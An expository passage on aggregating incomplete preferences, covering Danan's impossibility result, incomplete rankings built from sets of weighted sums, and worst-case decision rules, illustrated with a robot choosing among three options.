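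Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, proves that when preferences are incomplete, the only rule that meets all the usual requirements is indifferent between all options. The rule has to work for any sets of utility functions, rank every pair of options, and be indifferent whenever all the functions are. Its ranking of two options can't depend on the utilities of a third. It must also satisfy independence, the condition on mixed lotteries in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem.

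The proof uses the range of disagreement among the functions. Suppose they rate x anywhere from 10 points worse than y to 10 points better. Swapping x and y leaves this range the same, so a rule that has to rank them must treat them as equal. The requirements also imply that the rule must do the same for any narrower range within that one, even when every function rates x between 3 and 5 points better than y.

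One solution is to let the rule leave some pairs unranked, and to prefer an option only when every weighted sum in some set favours it. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) also accept an incomplete ranking, in their case because people disagree about how much inequality matters. Their planner uses a set of evaluation functions, which can differ in how much extra weight they give to whoever is worse off. In the three-option example, a plain sum favours X over Z by 10 to 8, while a sum of square roots favours Z by 4 to 3.2. A planner who used both would leave X and Z unranked.

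Another option is to give up independence and judge each choice by its lowest weighted sum, its worst case. Danan also describes a two-stage rule that follows unanimity where it gives an answer and otherwise uses the worst case. For the robot, unanimity doesn't choose among X, Y and Z, and the worst case picks Z. If the helper can toss a coin, the worst-case rule values X and Y at 0 each and the toss between them at 5, even though the toss can lead only to X or Y.
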